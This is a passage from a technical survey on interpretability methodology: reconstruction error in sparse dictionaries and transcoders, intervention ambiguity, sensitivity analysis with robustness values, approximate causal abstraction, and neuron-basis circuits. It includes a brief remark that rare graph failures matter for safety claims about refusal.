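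But these case studies are fairly coarse tests. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and often chose the range of layers with the largest effect. To change the output noticeably, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values instead of zero. They suspect that their interventions only partly capture the mechanisms. One possible reason is that part of the mechanism is in the reconstruction error, which would keep supporting the original answer after the features were removed.

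### What does it mean to set a feature?

Papers carry out the instruction "set this feature to 3" in different ways, although we have so far treated it as a single experiment. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) applies the clean edit described earlier to image features, keeping the reconstruction error, while *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) uses the cruder edit, which removes the error.

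Even the clean edit is ambiguous, because an edit meant to change one feature may also change other features and the error when the new activation is encoded. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same directions. Raising the first feature by one unit moves the activation by (1, 0). If both features are active, encoding the new activation gives a value that is 1 higher for the first feature, but also 0.6 higher for the second. The reconstruction therefore moves by (1.36, 0.48), and the error moves by (−0.36, −0.48).

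Philosophers of causation call this problem an ambiguous manipulation. In an example from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one harmful and one protective. Raising total cholesterol by ten points has no single effect on heart disease, because the effect depends on which kind rises. Similarly, many different activations give a feature the same value, but they may differ in their other features, their error and their effect on the output. A researcher can remove the ambiguity by specifying the complete edited activation, including what happens to the error, and whether any later step encodes the activation again.

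Each cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so the experimenter must also choose how to apply its contributions. Adding them all during an ordinary run can count the same effect twice. If a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and the change at layer 2 already causes part of the change at layer 3, adding the full contribution at layer 3 repeats that part. Constrained patching avoids this by fixing the MLP outputs in advance, but it also blocks real downstream effects within the range. Iterative patching, as Ameisen and colleagues call it, instead recomputes the features at each layer, but errors build up through repeated encoding.

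### When other components compensate

An ablation can also have little effect because another part of the model compensates for it. Ameisen and colleagues mention that initially inactive features may become active and dampen a perturbation.

How often this happens seems to depend on the dictionary. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, setting such a feature to zero significantly lowered the model's logit for the feature's word in 178 of 208 layers. But with the LlamaScope SAEs, the word returned to within twice its earlier rank among the model's predictions in 96–98% of cases. Features from Gemma Scope and from a set of BatchTopK SAEs were much harder to replace. Changing only the rule for selecting active features reversed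 the sign of the difference, so Cho and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the SAEs were trained.

If they are right, a small ablation effect may reflect how a dictionary divides up information rather than how the network uses it. In that case, the small effect would be a poor reason to delete the feature's edges from a graph.

Compensation can also distort the comparison between frozen and recomputed errors. Suppose removing A lowers B by 1.0 with the errors frozen, but by only 0.3 when the network recomputes them. The change in the errors then raises B by 0.7. This may come from a backup mechanism that is inactive until A is removed, so it is a real effect of the intervention but not necessarily a path in the intact computation. Replacing A with its value from a similar prompt, instead of zero, makes compensation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

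### Success without the right mechanism

Conversely, an intervention can work for the wrong reason. In the three-coordinate example from Lamsiyah and colleagues, a patch changes the output through a coordinate that is normally dormant. Their remedy is to test the parts of the patch separately. Giving the first coordinate its natural value from the other input changes nothing, because the output ignores that coordinate. Giving the second its natural value also changes nothing, because it is zero on both inputs. Only the artificial combination changes the output, which shows that the network doesn't normally use this route. Natural replacement values are also a useful check for feature edits, since an edit along a decoder direction can easily produce a combination that never occurs on real prompts.

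A related problem affects the faithfulness scores that researchers use to choose between circuits. To compute these scores, researchers replace everything outside the circuit, so the remaining parts receive inputs they would not normally get. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "context distortion" and ask whether it can make a worse circuit look better. They studied circuits of attention heads and other model components rather than SAE features.

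Researchers ran four automated circuit-finding methods 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained language models and compared circuits of equal size. They scored faithfulness by the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the original model's, replacing signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score agreed less often with the original model's answers on new prompts (or, for one task, gave fewer correct answers).

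The average loss from choosing the worse circuit was small, between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points. The measure of which circuit is better also replaces the signals outside the circuit, so it is also subject to context distortion. Some disagreement between the score and this measure is natural, because a small shift in probabilities can change an answer while a large one may not. The problem is more serious when the score replaces outside signals with zeros. The worse circuit then scored better in 38–44% of pairs, and for one method the average loss rose to 11.75 percentage points.

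To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits that the score ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts. They restored some of the original signals outside both circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. In 96 of the pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the wrong ranking on both sets of prompts. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so a few of these reversals may be luck. Still, in 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections, typically those into a single component, was enough.

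Reconstruction errors are part of this context when a circuit made only of features is scored. Ablating the errors can disturb the remaining features, as in the agreement circuits for Gemma-2-2B, so a graph may score highest because the ablation disturbs its features least. A simple check is to score competing graphs twice, once with the errors ablated and once with them restored to their original values. If the ranking changes, the score with ablated errors is a poor reason to prefer either graph as an account of the intact network.

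## Deciding how much reconstruction error is tolerable

Suppose a researcher has run these tests and found that 0.4 of a feature's effect on a target travels through the reconstruction error. That missing 0.4 may invalidate one claim but not another, so no single limit, such as an FVU below 10% or a completeness score above 0.9, can work for all claims.

### What each claim can survive

Let $d$ be the effect that S has on B along the path in the graph, and $m$ the effect that travels through the error. In the example with S, A, E and B, $d$ is 1.0 and $m$ is 0.4, so the total effect is 1.4. Suppose that another feature, T, has an effect of 1.2 on B, all of it along paths in the graph. From the least to the most demanding, four claims that someone might make are:

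| Claim | What it requires | Result when $d = 1.0$ and $m = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| S affects B through A | $d$ is not zero | True |
| Raising S raises B | $d + m > 0$ | True |
| T affects B more than S does | $d + m < 1.2$ | False |
| S affects B only through A | $m = 0$ on every route | False |

The first claim can hold with any amount of reconstruction error. If changing S changes A, and a clean edit to A changes B, then S affects B through A. This would be true even if $m$ were −1.0 and the total effect were zero.

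A claim about the sign of the total effect is wrong when the missing effect has the opposite sign to the effect in the graph and a larger magnitude. Suppose the path in the graph carries an effect of 0.3 and the error carries −0.5. The total is −0.2, so raising S lowers B, although the graph shows only a positive influence. If the path carried 1.0, the same error would not reverse the sign.

A comparison can be wrong even when every sign is right. The graph gives T an effect of 1.2 and S an effect of 1.0, but S's true effect is larger than T's. If the graph also misses part of T's effect, T's lead of 0.2 is safe only if the two missing parts together can't shift the comparison by 0.2 or more in S's favor. A lead of 5 to 1 would tolerate much more error than this lead, and more than the sign of a very weak effect would. The order in the table is therefore only a guide, because the sizes of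 the effects also matter.

No reconstruction error is tolerable for the last claim. Even a total effect of zero through the error wouldn't establish it, because the effects of two missing routes could cancel. An author would do better to claim that no more than, say, 0.1 of the effect on these prompts travels outside the graph, because an experiment can at least contradict that.

### Small errors that matter and large ones that don't

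$m$ depends on the target's weight on the error as well as on the error's size. Suppose the part of an activation that the dictionary reconstructs has a variance of 99, and the error has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with it. The FVU is 1%. If the target has a weight of 0.5 on the reconstructed part and 10 on the error, they contribute variances of about 25 and 100 to its input, so the error accounts for about 80% of the input's variance. With another dictionary the FVU might be 40%, but if the target's weight on that error is zero, the error has no direct effect on the target.

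Similarly, in Pythia-70M, the SAE that raised the loss most when inserted explained 96% of the variance. Completeness and replacement scores don't solve the problem either, because they are calculated from absolute values and can't show whether a missing effect would reverse a sign.

It is possible to put a limit on the direct effect without an experiment. If an intervention changes the error by a vector $\Delta e$, and the target reads the stream along $u$, then

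$$|u \cdot \Delta e| \le \lVert u \rVert\, \lVert \Delta e \rVert .$$

If $\lVert u \rVert = 2$ and the error changes by a vector of length 0.2, the target's input can change by at most 0.4 through this route. If the path in the graph changes that input by 1.0, this error can't reverse the sign of the change. The error's actual effect through this route is usually far below the limit, since two vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions seldom point the same way. The limit also doesn't cover effects that pass through other layers.

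### Sensitivity analysis for graphs inferred from observation

A researcher who has only recorded activations has no experimental estimate of $m$. Statisticians are usually in this position, and Ni argues that researchers should assess how sensitive a causal analysis is to its identifying assumptions. For omitted variables, this means calculating how strong a confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

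*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) starts by expressing the bias in a regression slope as the confounder's "impact times its imbalance". In the regression of B on A, the impact is how much B changes per unit of E when A stays the same, which is 0.8. The imbalance is how much E differs between inputs whose values of A differ by one unit, which is $0.5/2 = 0.25$. Their product is 0.2, so the slope is 1.2 instead of 1.0.

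Both factors depend on the units of the confounder, which makes them hard to judge when nobody knows what the confounder is. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore rewrite the formula with partial $R^2$ values. A partial $R^2$ is the share of the variance in one variable that another explains, after the regression has accounted for the variables already in it. For a treatment $D$, an outcome $Y$, recorded covariates $X$ and an omitted confounder $Z$,

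$$|\text{bias}| = \sqrt{\frac{R^2_{Y\sim Z\mid D,X}\; R^2_{D\sim Z\mid X}}{1 - R^2_{D\sim Z\mid X}}}\;\cdot\;\frac{\mathrm{sd}(Y^{\perp D,X})}{\mathrm{sd}(D^{\perp X})}.$$

The last fraction is the standard deviation of what $D$ and $X$ leave unexplained in $Y$, divided by the standard deviation of what $X$ leaves unexplained in $D$. In our example, with A as the treatment and no covariates, E explains 10% of the variance in A and all the variance in B that A does not explain. The square root is therefore $\sqrt{0.1/0.9} = 1/3$, the fraction is 0.6, and the bias is again 0.2.

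### The robustness value

To summarize how much confounding an estimate can withstand, Cinelli and Hazlett define a robustness value. It is the partial $R^2$ that a confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to bring the estimate to zero. It depends only on the partial $R^2$ of the treatment with the outcome, through $f^2 = R^2/(1-R^2)$:

$$\mathrm{RV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right).$$

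Suppose a feature has a partial $R^2$ of 0.20 with its target. Then $f^2 = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, and

$$\mathrm{RV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{0.0625 + 1} - 0.25\right) \approx 0.39 .$$

A confounder that explains 39% of the remaining variance in both the feature and the target would eliminate the edge, and one that explains less of both would not. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) points out that a confounder that explains less than 39% in one would have to explain more than 39% in the other to eliminate the edge. If it explains all the remaining variance in the target, it needs to explain only 20% of the remaining variance in the feature. This minimum always equals the original partial $R^2$, so Cinelli and Hazlett recommend reporting the partial $R^2$ too.

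Claims about size need a stricter test than claims about sign. Replacing $f$ with $f/2$ in the same formula gives the amount of confounding that would halve the estimate, here only 22% on each side.

A reconstruction error closely related to the feature can distort the estimate more than one equally closely related to the target. A confounder that explains 60% of the target and 10% of the feature would remove about half of this estimate, while one with those percentages reversed would remove over three quarters.

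### Is 0.39 a good score?

A robustness value of 0.39 doesn't establish that an edge is real, since the false edge between J and K has a higher one. Their correlation is 0.5, so the partial $R^2$ is 0.25 and the robustness value is 0.43. E explains 50% of J and a third of the variance in K that J leaves unexplained, which is exactly enough to produce the whole association.

For this reason, Cinelli and Hazlett refuse to propose a threshold, and they believe no meaningful universal one is possible. A value of 15% might be reassuring if the researcher knows how people came to receive the treatment, but useless if nobody knows. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) likewise notes that such measures usually require a direct judgment about how large the bias could plausibly be.

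One way to judge this is to compare the unknown confounder with a known variable. Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate this with a survey from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages had more favorable attitudes toward peace. The robustness value of this association is 13.9%. Within a village, gender was probably the most important influence on who was attacked. A confounder as strong as gender would explain 12% of the remaining variance in attitudes but only 1% in injuries, so it couldn't remove the association.

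An interpretability researcher might similarly argue that the error is no stronger than the best recorded feature, but would need to account for how omitting a confounder also distorts the apparent strength of recorded variables. In a simulation, Cinelli and Hazlett gave a treatment no effect on an outcome and made a recorded covariate and a hidden confounder exactly alike. The regression estimated an effect of 0.5. A researcher who used the covariate's observed strength in place of the confounder's would have lowered that estimate only to 0.31, although the true effect was zero. Their paper gives bounds that correct for this distortion.

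More data doesn't make an edge more robust to reconstruction error. Cinelli and Hazlett point out that a $t$-value of 200 corresponds to 99.75% of the variance with 100 degrees of freedom, but to less than 0.5% with 10 million. Feature activations are easy to record on 10 million tokens, and an edge with a $t$-value of 200 would then look overwhelmingly significant, although its robustness value would be only about 6%.

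### Using the recorded error

In most fields, researchers use sensitivity analysis because they can't measure the omitted variable. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that data alone can't refute even the assumption that omitted variables cause no bias. In a neural network, researchers can compute the reconstruction error on every prompt, so they can calculate its two partial $R^2$ values instead of guessing them.

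The error has thousands of coordinates, but Cinelli and Hazlett show that a set of omitted variables biases the estimate only through one combination, in which each variable is weighted by its effect on the outcome. For a later feature that reads the error directly along $u$, that combination is $u \cdot e$. One can then add $u \cdot e$ to the regression and see how much the edge changes.

The robustness value is therefore most useful to someone who has a published graph but not the activations behind it. If a paper gives an edge's $t$-value and degrees of freedom, a reader can calculate $f = t/\sqrt{\text{df}}$ and use it to get the robustness value.

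These formulas concern a single coefficient in a linear regression, while features have thresholds and paths have several steps. The assumption of linearity is the easier problem to address. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) derives a bound of the same product form that holds for every distribution. The bound applies to the correlation left between two variables after conditioning on an embedding, a vector that summarizes a richer object. Adjusting for features instead of the whole activation is similar to conditioning on an embedding.

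Paths are harder to assess than single edges, because each edge in a path has its own bias. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) explains that Cinelli and Hazlett's original strategy does not directly apply to a standard regression method for mediation with several mediators. A long path through a feature graph has many mediators, so a high robustness value for each edge does not guarantee a high value for the path.

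### Why FVU can't stand in for a partial $R^2$

An FVU below the robustness value does not show that an edge is safe, even though FVU and a partial $R^2$ are both shares of variance. An edge with a robustness value of 39% could still be unsafe when the dictionary leaves only 5% of the variance unexplained.

An edge can be false even when the FVU is far below the edge's robustness value. If E, with its variance of 1, is the entire error in an activation whose total variance is 100, the FVU is only 1%, compared with a robustness value of 43% for the edge between J and K. The edge is still false because E makes up half of J. Conversely, an error with 40% of the activation's variance causes no bias if it is uncorrelated with the feature.

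FVU divides by the variance of the whole activation, usually on general text, but the bias depends on shares of the variance of two particular variables on the graph's own prompts. Converting one to the other requires knowing the directions involved, and someone who knows those can calculate the partial $R^2$ values directly.

### Measuring how far the simple model strays

If someone has tested a graph by intervention, a more direct standard is how closely its predictions match what the network does. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) makes this standard precise for any pair of causal models where one simplifies the other.

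Their example is El Niño, a climate pattern in the equatorial Pacific. The detailed model relates a map of wind speeds to a map of sea temperatures. The simple model has one variable summarizing the winds and one summarizing the temperatures. After a change in the winds, we can get the temperature summary in two ways. We can compute the new temperature map with the detailed model and then summarize it, or we can summarize the winds first and use the simple model to predict the temperature summary. If the two results always agree, the simple model is an exact abstraction. Otherwise, its error is the distance between them.

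For a network $L$ and a graph $H$, let $\tau$ translate activations into the graph's variables and $\omega$ translate an intervention on the network into one on the graph. In a slightly simplified notation, the graph is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction if

$$\max_{x,\,i}\; \mathrm{dist}\Big(\tau\big(L(x, i)\big),\; H\big(x, \omega(i)\big)\Big) \le \alpha ,$$

where $x$ ranges over the inputs and $i$ over the interventions that the researcher has decided to allow.

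For example, a graph that contains only A and B might predict $B = A$ when the network computes $B = A + 0.8E$. Whatever value we give A, the prediction is wrong by 0.8 times the size of E. If E stays between −0.5 and 0.5 on the chosen inputs, $\alpha$ is 0.4. If E reaches 3 on unusual inputs, including them raises $\alpha$ to 2.4, even though the dictionary and the graph are the same.

The graph does, however, predict the *change* in B correctly, since raising A by one unit raises B by one unit in both models. Whether it counts as accurate therefore depends on the distance we choose. Beckers and colleagues leave this choice open because different researchers care about different variables, and they suggest giving each variable a weight. This suits circuit graphs well, because a graph only has to get the output right to support a claim about the sign of an effect on the output, while a claim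 about the route also requires weight on the features in between.

Counting the edges on which two causal graphs disagree, the usual way to compare them, would miss these differences. Beckers and colleagues reject this method because it doesn't compare the effects of interventions, and one omitted edge can matter more than ten others.

They also prove a result that shows why a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee an accurate graph. Suppose a replacement model, such as one built from transcoders, stays within $\alpha$ of the real network under every allowed intervention, and a graph is an exact abstraction of the replacement. The graph is then within $k\alpha$ of the real network, where $k$ is the largest factor by which translation into the graph's variables magnifies a difference between the two models. If the replacement is off by at most 0.1 but translation into one of the graph's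 features magnifies the difference tenfold, the graph may be off by 1.0. They note that, in general, the distance measured in the models' variables may be unrelated to the distance measured in the graph's variables.

A training loss can sometimes limit this kind of error. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) learns a simple causal model from a detailed one and proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the approximation error shrinks in proportion to the learning objective. An ordinary SAE has no such guarantee because its objective doesn't measure how later layers respond to an intervention.

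### Average and worst case

The definition above uses the worst case, which is often too strict. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. In principle, one could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no ordinary heater would, so a model of room temperature doesn't need to account for it. Likewise, a researcher can push activations into states that no prompt would produce, and a graph of verb agreement doesn't have to predict what happens in those states.

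Geiger and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction more flexibly, using a distance, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the average, that summarizes the results. In their example, the detailed model adds two whole numbers and the simple one works only with multiples of ten. For 17 + 25, the detailed model gives 42, which rounds down to 40, while the simple model adds 10 and 20 to get 30. The simple model is exactly right 55% of the time and off by 10 the rest of the time, when the last digits add up to ten or more. The average error is 4.5, although no single error is that size.

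An average score can hide that a circuit graph works on some inputs and fails on others, as it did for the agreement circuit that worked on about half the prompts. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for the subsets of inputs on which an abstraction holds, instead of giving one overall score. For someone deciding whether to rely on a graph, "accurate when the sentence has one noun before the verb" is more useful than "75% accurate".

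The choice of interventions can matter as much as the choice of inputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, tested simplified versions of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Each test replaced some of the internal values computed for one image with those from another, in both the original and the simplified network, and checked whether the two still gave the same answer. One simplified network agreed with the original 98% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 56% of the time when the chance was 50%. A fidelity score therefore means little without a description of the interventions used to measure it.

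For safety claims, rare failures are often the ones that matter. Suppose a graph is meant to explain why a model refuses dangerous requests, and its prediction is off by 0.01 on 999 prompts and by 5 on one. The average error is about 0.015, but if an error of 2 is enough to turn a predicted refusal into compliance, the graph fails on one prompt in a thousand, and people trying to get around the refusal will search for prompts like that one. Dictionaries also tend to do badly on unusual inputs, such as the disguised request for malicious software. Joshi and colleagues warn that inducing refusal by editing activations doesn't show that the result holds for new jailbreaks.

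Beckers and colleagues offer an option between the average and the worst case, the probability that the prediction is off by more than some amount $\beta$. This seems the most practical choice for many safety claims, because whoever makes the claim can set $\beta$ at the smallest error that would change a decision. But random testing can only show that such errors are rare. If none occur in 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that they affect fewer than about one prompt in a thousand. For a model that answers a million prompts a day, that still allows up to about 1,000 such errors a day.

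It is better to look for failures deliberately. Asiaee describes how to do this without biasing the average, by running more tests where failures seem likely and giving each of those tests less weight in the estimate. In the digit experiments, this was more useful for finding failures than for confirming that a network was accurate. Asiaee also notes that a precise estimate of a score does not establish that the simple model has captured the right causal structure. Neither method covers inputs outside the chosen set, which an attacker is free to use.

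### What to report

Even researchers who worry about confounding seldom report how much of it their results could withstand. Cinelli and Hazlett cite a count of 64 papers from leading political science journals in 2017 that clearly described a strategy for causal inference other than a randomized experiment. Only four of them included a formal sensitivity analysis. One reason, they suggest, is the lack of simple numbers to put in a table. Lin and Liu's request that interpretability papers state their assumptions could meet the same fate unless it is easy to follow, so a short list may be more useful than a thorough one:

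- The claim, in words that make clear which of the four kinds it is. "Raising S raises B" and "S affects B only through A" need different evidence.
- The inputs and interventions it covers, including how the author chose the prompts, how large the edits were, and whether the error stayed fixed during them.
- The size of the error on those inputs, with the number of active features. FVU belongs here, as a description of the dictionary and not as a pass mark.
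- The effect through the error, from runs with the error frozen and recomputed, with its range across prompts as well as its average. For a graph inferred from observation, the author can give the error's partial $R^2$ with the feature and the target, or the robustness value if the error is unavailable.
- What would overturn the conclusion. For example: "The graph gives S an effect of 1.0 on B. The sign would reverse if the effect through the error fell below −1.0, and the lowest value on 2,000 prompts was −0.3."

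## Reducing reconstruction error, or choosing variables that leave none

If the effect through the error is large enough to overturn a claim, a researcher can weaken the claim, improve the dictionary, or build the graph from different variables. Improving the dictionary shrinks the error but never removes it. Using the network's own neurons as nodes leaves no error in the MLPs, though the graph may be too large to read.

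### Wider dictionaries and more active features

The simplest ways to reduce reconstruction error are to give the dictionary more features or to let more of them be active at once. Zhuo and colleagues tested both on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base. Doubling the number of features lowered the FVU by about 11%, and doubling the number active on each token lowered it by about 9%. These reductions are relative, so either change would take an FVU of 27% to roughly 24–25%.

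The trends follow power laws. With $m$ features per layer and $k$ active features per layer,

$$\mathrm{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}.$$

If these scaling laws continued to hold, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features or over 200 times as many active ones. The transcoders already had 360 active features per token, so the second option would require about 75,000, and nobody could read the resulting graph. These estimates may be too low, since the researchers fitted each law over only a fourfold range and widening the transcoders may reach the error floor mentioned earlier.

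Many of the extra features in a wide dictionary also seem arbitrary. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted the features that closely matched a feature in the other transcoder in both the direction they read and the direction they write. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a match. With a million, only 22,000 did, so about 98% of the features depended on the random start. A wider dictionary may therefore reduce the error while making it more likely that a second training run would lead to a graph with different paths.

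### Moving active features between layers

Some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed ten active features at each of the model's 36 layers, the FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15–19, and under 4% in the last layer. Their method, Cross-Layer TopK (November 2026), instead ranks a token's features from all layers together by the total size of what each would write, and keeps the top 360. Most of the middle layers then have 12–14 active features, while the last layer has fewer than one on average.

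This lowered the overall FVU only from 27.64% to 27.07%, but it lowered the FVU in layers 15–19 by 1.3–1.6 percentage points and raised the replacement score by 0.04. The number of active features stayed the same, so the graphs should be no harder to read. However, the error rose in all of the last nine layers, by up to 2.2 points, so the older method might be better for claims about a path through those layers.

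Sharing the limit across a batch of tokens as well lowered the FVU slightly in training, to 26.98%. A single prompt has no batch, so in use this method needs a fixed activation threshold for each feature. The estimated thresholds were too high, especially for rare features, and the FVU rose to 29.04%.

### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

All of these designs are cross-layer transcoders, and moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brings a much larger gain in the replacement score, mostly by shortening the paths. But each layer's features then need a separate decoder for that layer and every later one, so a 36-layer model needs 666 decoders instead of 36. Zhuo and colleagues say that the resources these decoders require kept them from training larger transcoders.

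The short paths may also be wrong. A cross-layer feature counts only once toward the sparsity limit, however many layers it writes to. Suppose a network recognizes "Dallas" in an early layer, and a middle layer reads this and adds "Texas". An accurate description has two features, one for each step. But a single feature that writes "Dallas" early and "Texas" in the middle reconstructs the activations on ordinary text equally well and leaves room for another feature. If someone erases "Dallas" from the residual stream between the two layers, the network will no longer compute "Texas", but the single feature will still write it.

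Georg Lange and colleagues argue that training favors cross-layer transcoders that learn unfaithful circuits, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found some preliminary support for this. In two open cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original MLP, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This evidence is indirect, because a feature could describe a real computation without resembling any single neuron. A researcher can test a feature more directly by intervening between two of the layers it writes to, as in the Dallas example.

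Cross-Layer TopK may increase the incentive. It gives some early layers more active features than their low error seems to require. Layer 3, for example, has about 14. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to early features being able to write to every later layer with little extra overhead. Some of the improvement in the replacement score could therefore come from additional shortcuts, though nobody seems to have tested this.

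### Searching for better activations

An ordinary encoder calculates every feature's activation in a single step. One could instead search, on each input, for the sparse combination of features that best reconstructs the model's activation. In theory this can help a great deal. Shi and colleagues explain that to read back every combination of features, a single linear map needs a layer whose width is nearly quadratic in the number of features, while a search for sparse solutions can succeed with a width that is linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor. A dictionary's encoder isn't purely linear, so it has less to gain. When Engels and colleagues tried such a search with the decoder held fixed, the FVU fell by only 3–5%.

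The search would also make edges harder to calculate. Suppose the features have the two overlapping directions used earlier, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1, 0). The one-step encoder gives the features values of 1 and 0.6, which leaves an error of (−0.36, −0.48). A search finds the values 1 and 0, which leave no error. If an upstream feature then adds (0.6, 0.8) to the activation, the usual formula gives it an edge of 0.6 to the first feature. But the search finds new values of 1 and 1, so the first feature's value hasn't changed. With a search, each feature's activation depends on which other features can explain the same input, so the weights alone no longer determine the edges.

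### Adding a dense side channel

Another option is to let a learned linear map from the MLP's input $x$ account for part of the output that the features miss:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i a_i d_i + Wx.$$

Because the map is linear, a researcher can trace the influence of earlier features through it, which an error node in an attribution graph does not allow. In the example with S, A, E and B, the map could learn the part of E that comes from S and so restore the missing edge of 0.4 from S to B. But $W$ is dense and mixes everything in $x$, so the graph would show that S affects B without any features to explain how.

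Shabalin and Piotrowski added such a map to a sparse model made of neurons. The map lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, so in their test the extra variance it explained had little effect on the predictions. A lower FVU obtained this way is not a good reason to trust a graph more.

### Neurons as nodes

The neurons of an MLP are its hidden units. In the gated MLPs of most current language models, neuron $i$ calculates two linear functions of the residual stream, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and combines them into an activation $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth nonlinear function. The MLP's output is then

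$$y = \sum_i a_i w_i,$$

where each $w_i$ is a fixed vector. This looks just like a transcoder's reconstruction, except that it is exact. A graph that contains all the neurons therefore has no MLP error nodes.

Such a graph can need far fewer nodes than earlier tests suggested, which weakens the usual objection that it needs too many. In the tests by Marks and colleagues, neuron circuits needed far more nodes than feature circuits. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of $y$, which mix the contributions of many neurons. Using the activations $a_i$ instead made circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B. Scoring the neurons by relevance patching instead of integrated gradients closed most of the remaining gap with SAEs.

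With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement, and ablating them removed almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. This matched the SAE circuits, even though those could include error nodes.

The result is fairly good evidence that a small neuron graph can omit the rest without losing the behavior. The researchers set every other neuron to its average, so variation in those neurons could not have contributed to the score. However, the test used only four simple kinds of sentence, with 40 held-out pairs for each. It also left attention running normally, so the graph doesn't account for what attention contributes. And since the score was measured in an ablated model, the omitted neurons may still affect the behavior in the intact one.

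Neurons also make the edges less exact. A transcoder feature's activation is linear in its input once it passes its threshold, but a gated neuron multiplies two quantities, $\sigma(g)$ and $u$, that both depend on the input. The method of Arora and colleagues holds the gate's nonlinear factor constant and splits the attribution equally between the two quantities. Suppose $g$ is 2, $u$ is 3 and $\sigma(g)$ is roughly $g$, as it is for large values. An upstream change that raises $g$ to 3 then raises the activation from 6 to 9, but the edge predicts an increase of only 1.5. Using neurons therefore moves some of the inaccuracy from the nodes to the edges, and the graph still needs testing by intervention.

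### Neurons and transcoders at the same sparsity

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with MLPs in which only the most active neurons contribute. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two units because they respond to different inputs and push the output in opposite directions.

Simply discarding the weaker neurons worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B the FVU was above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. One possible reason is cancellation. If a strong neuron contributes +5 along some direction and many weak ones contribute −4 together, keeping only the strong one gives 5 when the true value is 1. The researchers therefore trained a linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the comparison was mixed:

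| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Matching the model's predictions (KL divergence) | Neurons did better |
| Reconstructing the MLP's output (FVU) | Transcoders did much better |

Other tests used the neuron activations themselves:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicting a concept from a few units | Neurons matched or beat all eight transcoders |
| Having a unit that fires on a given two-word phrase | Transcoders did so for 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, neurons for almost none |
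| Interpretability of the strongest activations | About equal |
| Interpretability over the whole range of activations | Transcoders did better |
| Replacement score with 10–100 active units | Gemma Scope transcoders did better, TopK transcoders did not |

The last result matters most to someone who wants to trace an output back to the prompt. Keeping every neuron gives a replacement score of 1, but in graphs small enough for people to read, Gemma Scope transcoders leave less of the influence unexplained than neurons do. A neuron graph may also have no single node for a specific phrase, so a claim about that phrase would have to refer to a group of neurons.

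The two options overlap because many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Across 13 open transcoders, these copies made up a large share of the active features in late layers. In the Gemma 3 family, the share rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest.

The copies also account for most of what transcoders get right about small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how its output responds to a tiny change in its input, with the transcoder's. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron-like features alone also reached about 0.3, but the other features reached only about 0.05. This fits the earlier finding that a transcoder can match an MLP on a prompt and still mispredict the effect of an intervention. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test larger interventions, though, and a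 feature could be useful for those without matching the MLP's response to tiny ones.

### What neurons represent

Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that most of this apparent confusion arises during training, when a neuron may branch out from one pattern to related ones. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

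These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against relying on the exact numbers. They depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as a single job. Weak activations matter especially in a causal graph, because many of them together can have a large effect.

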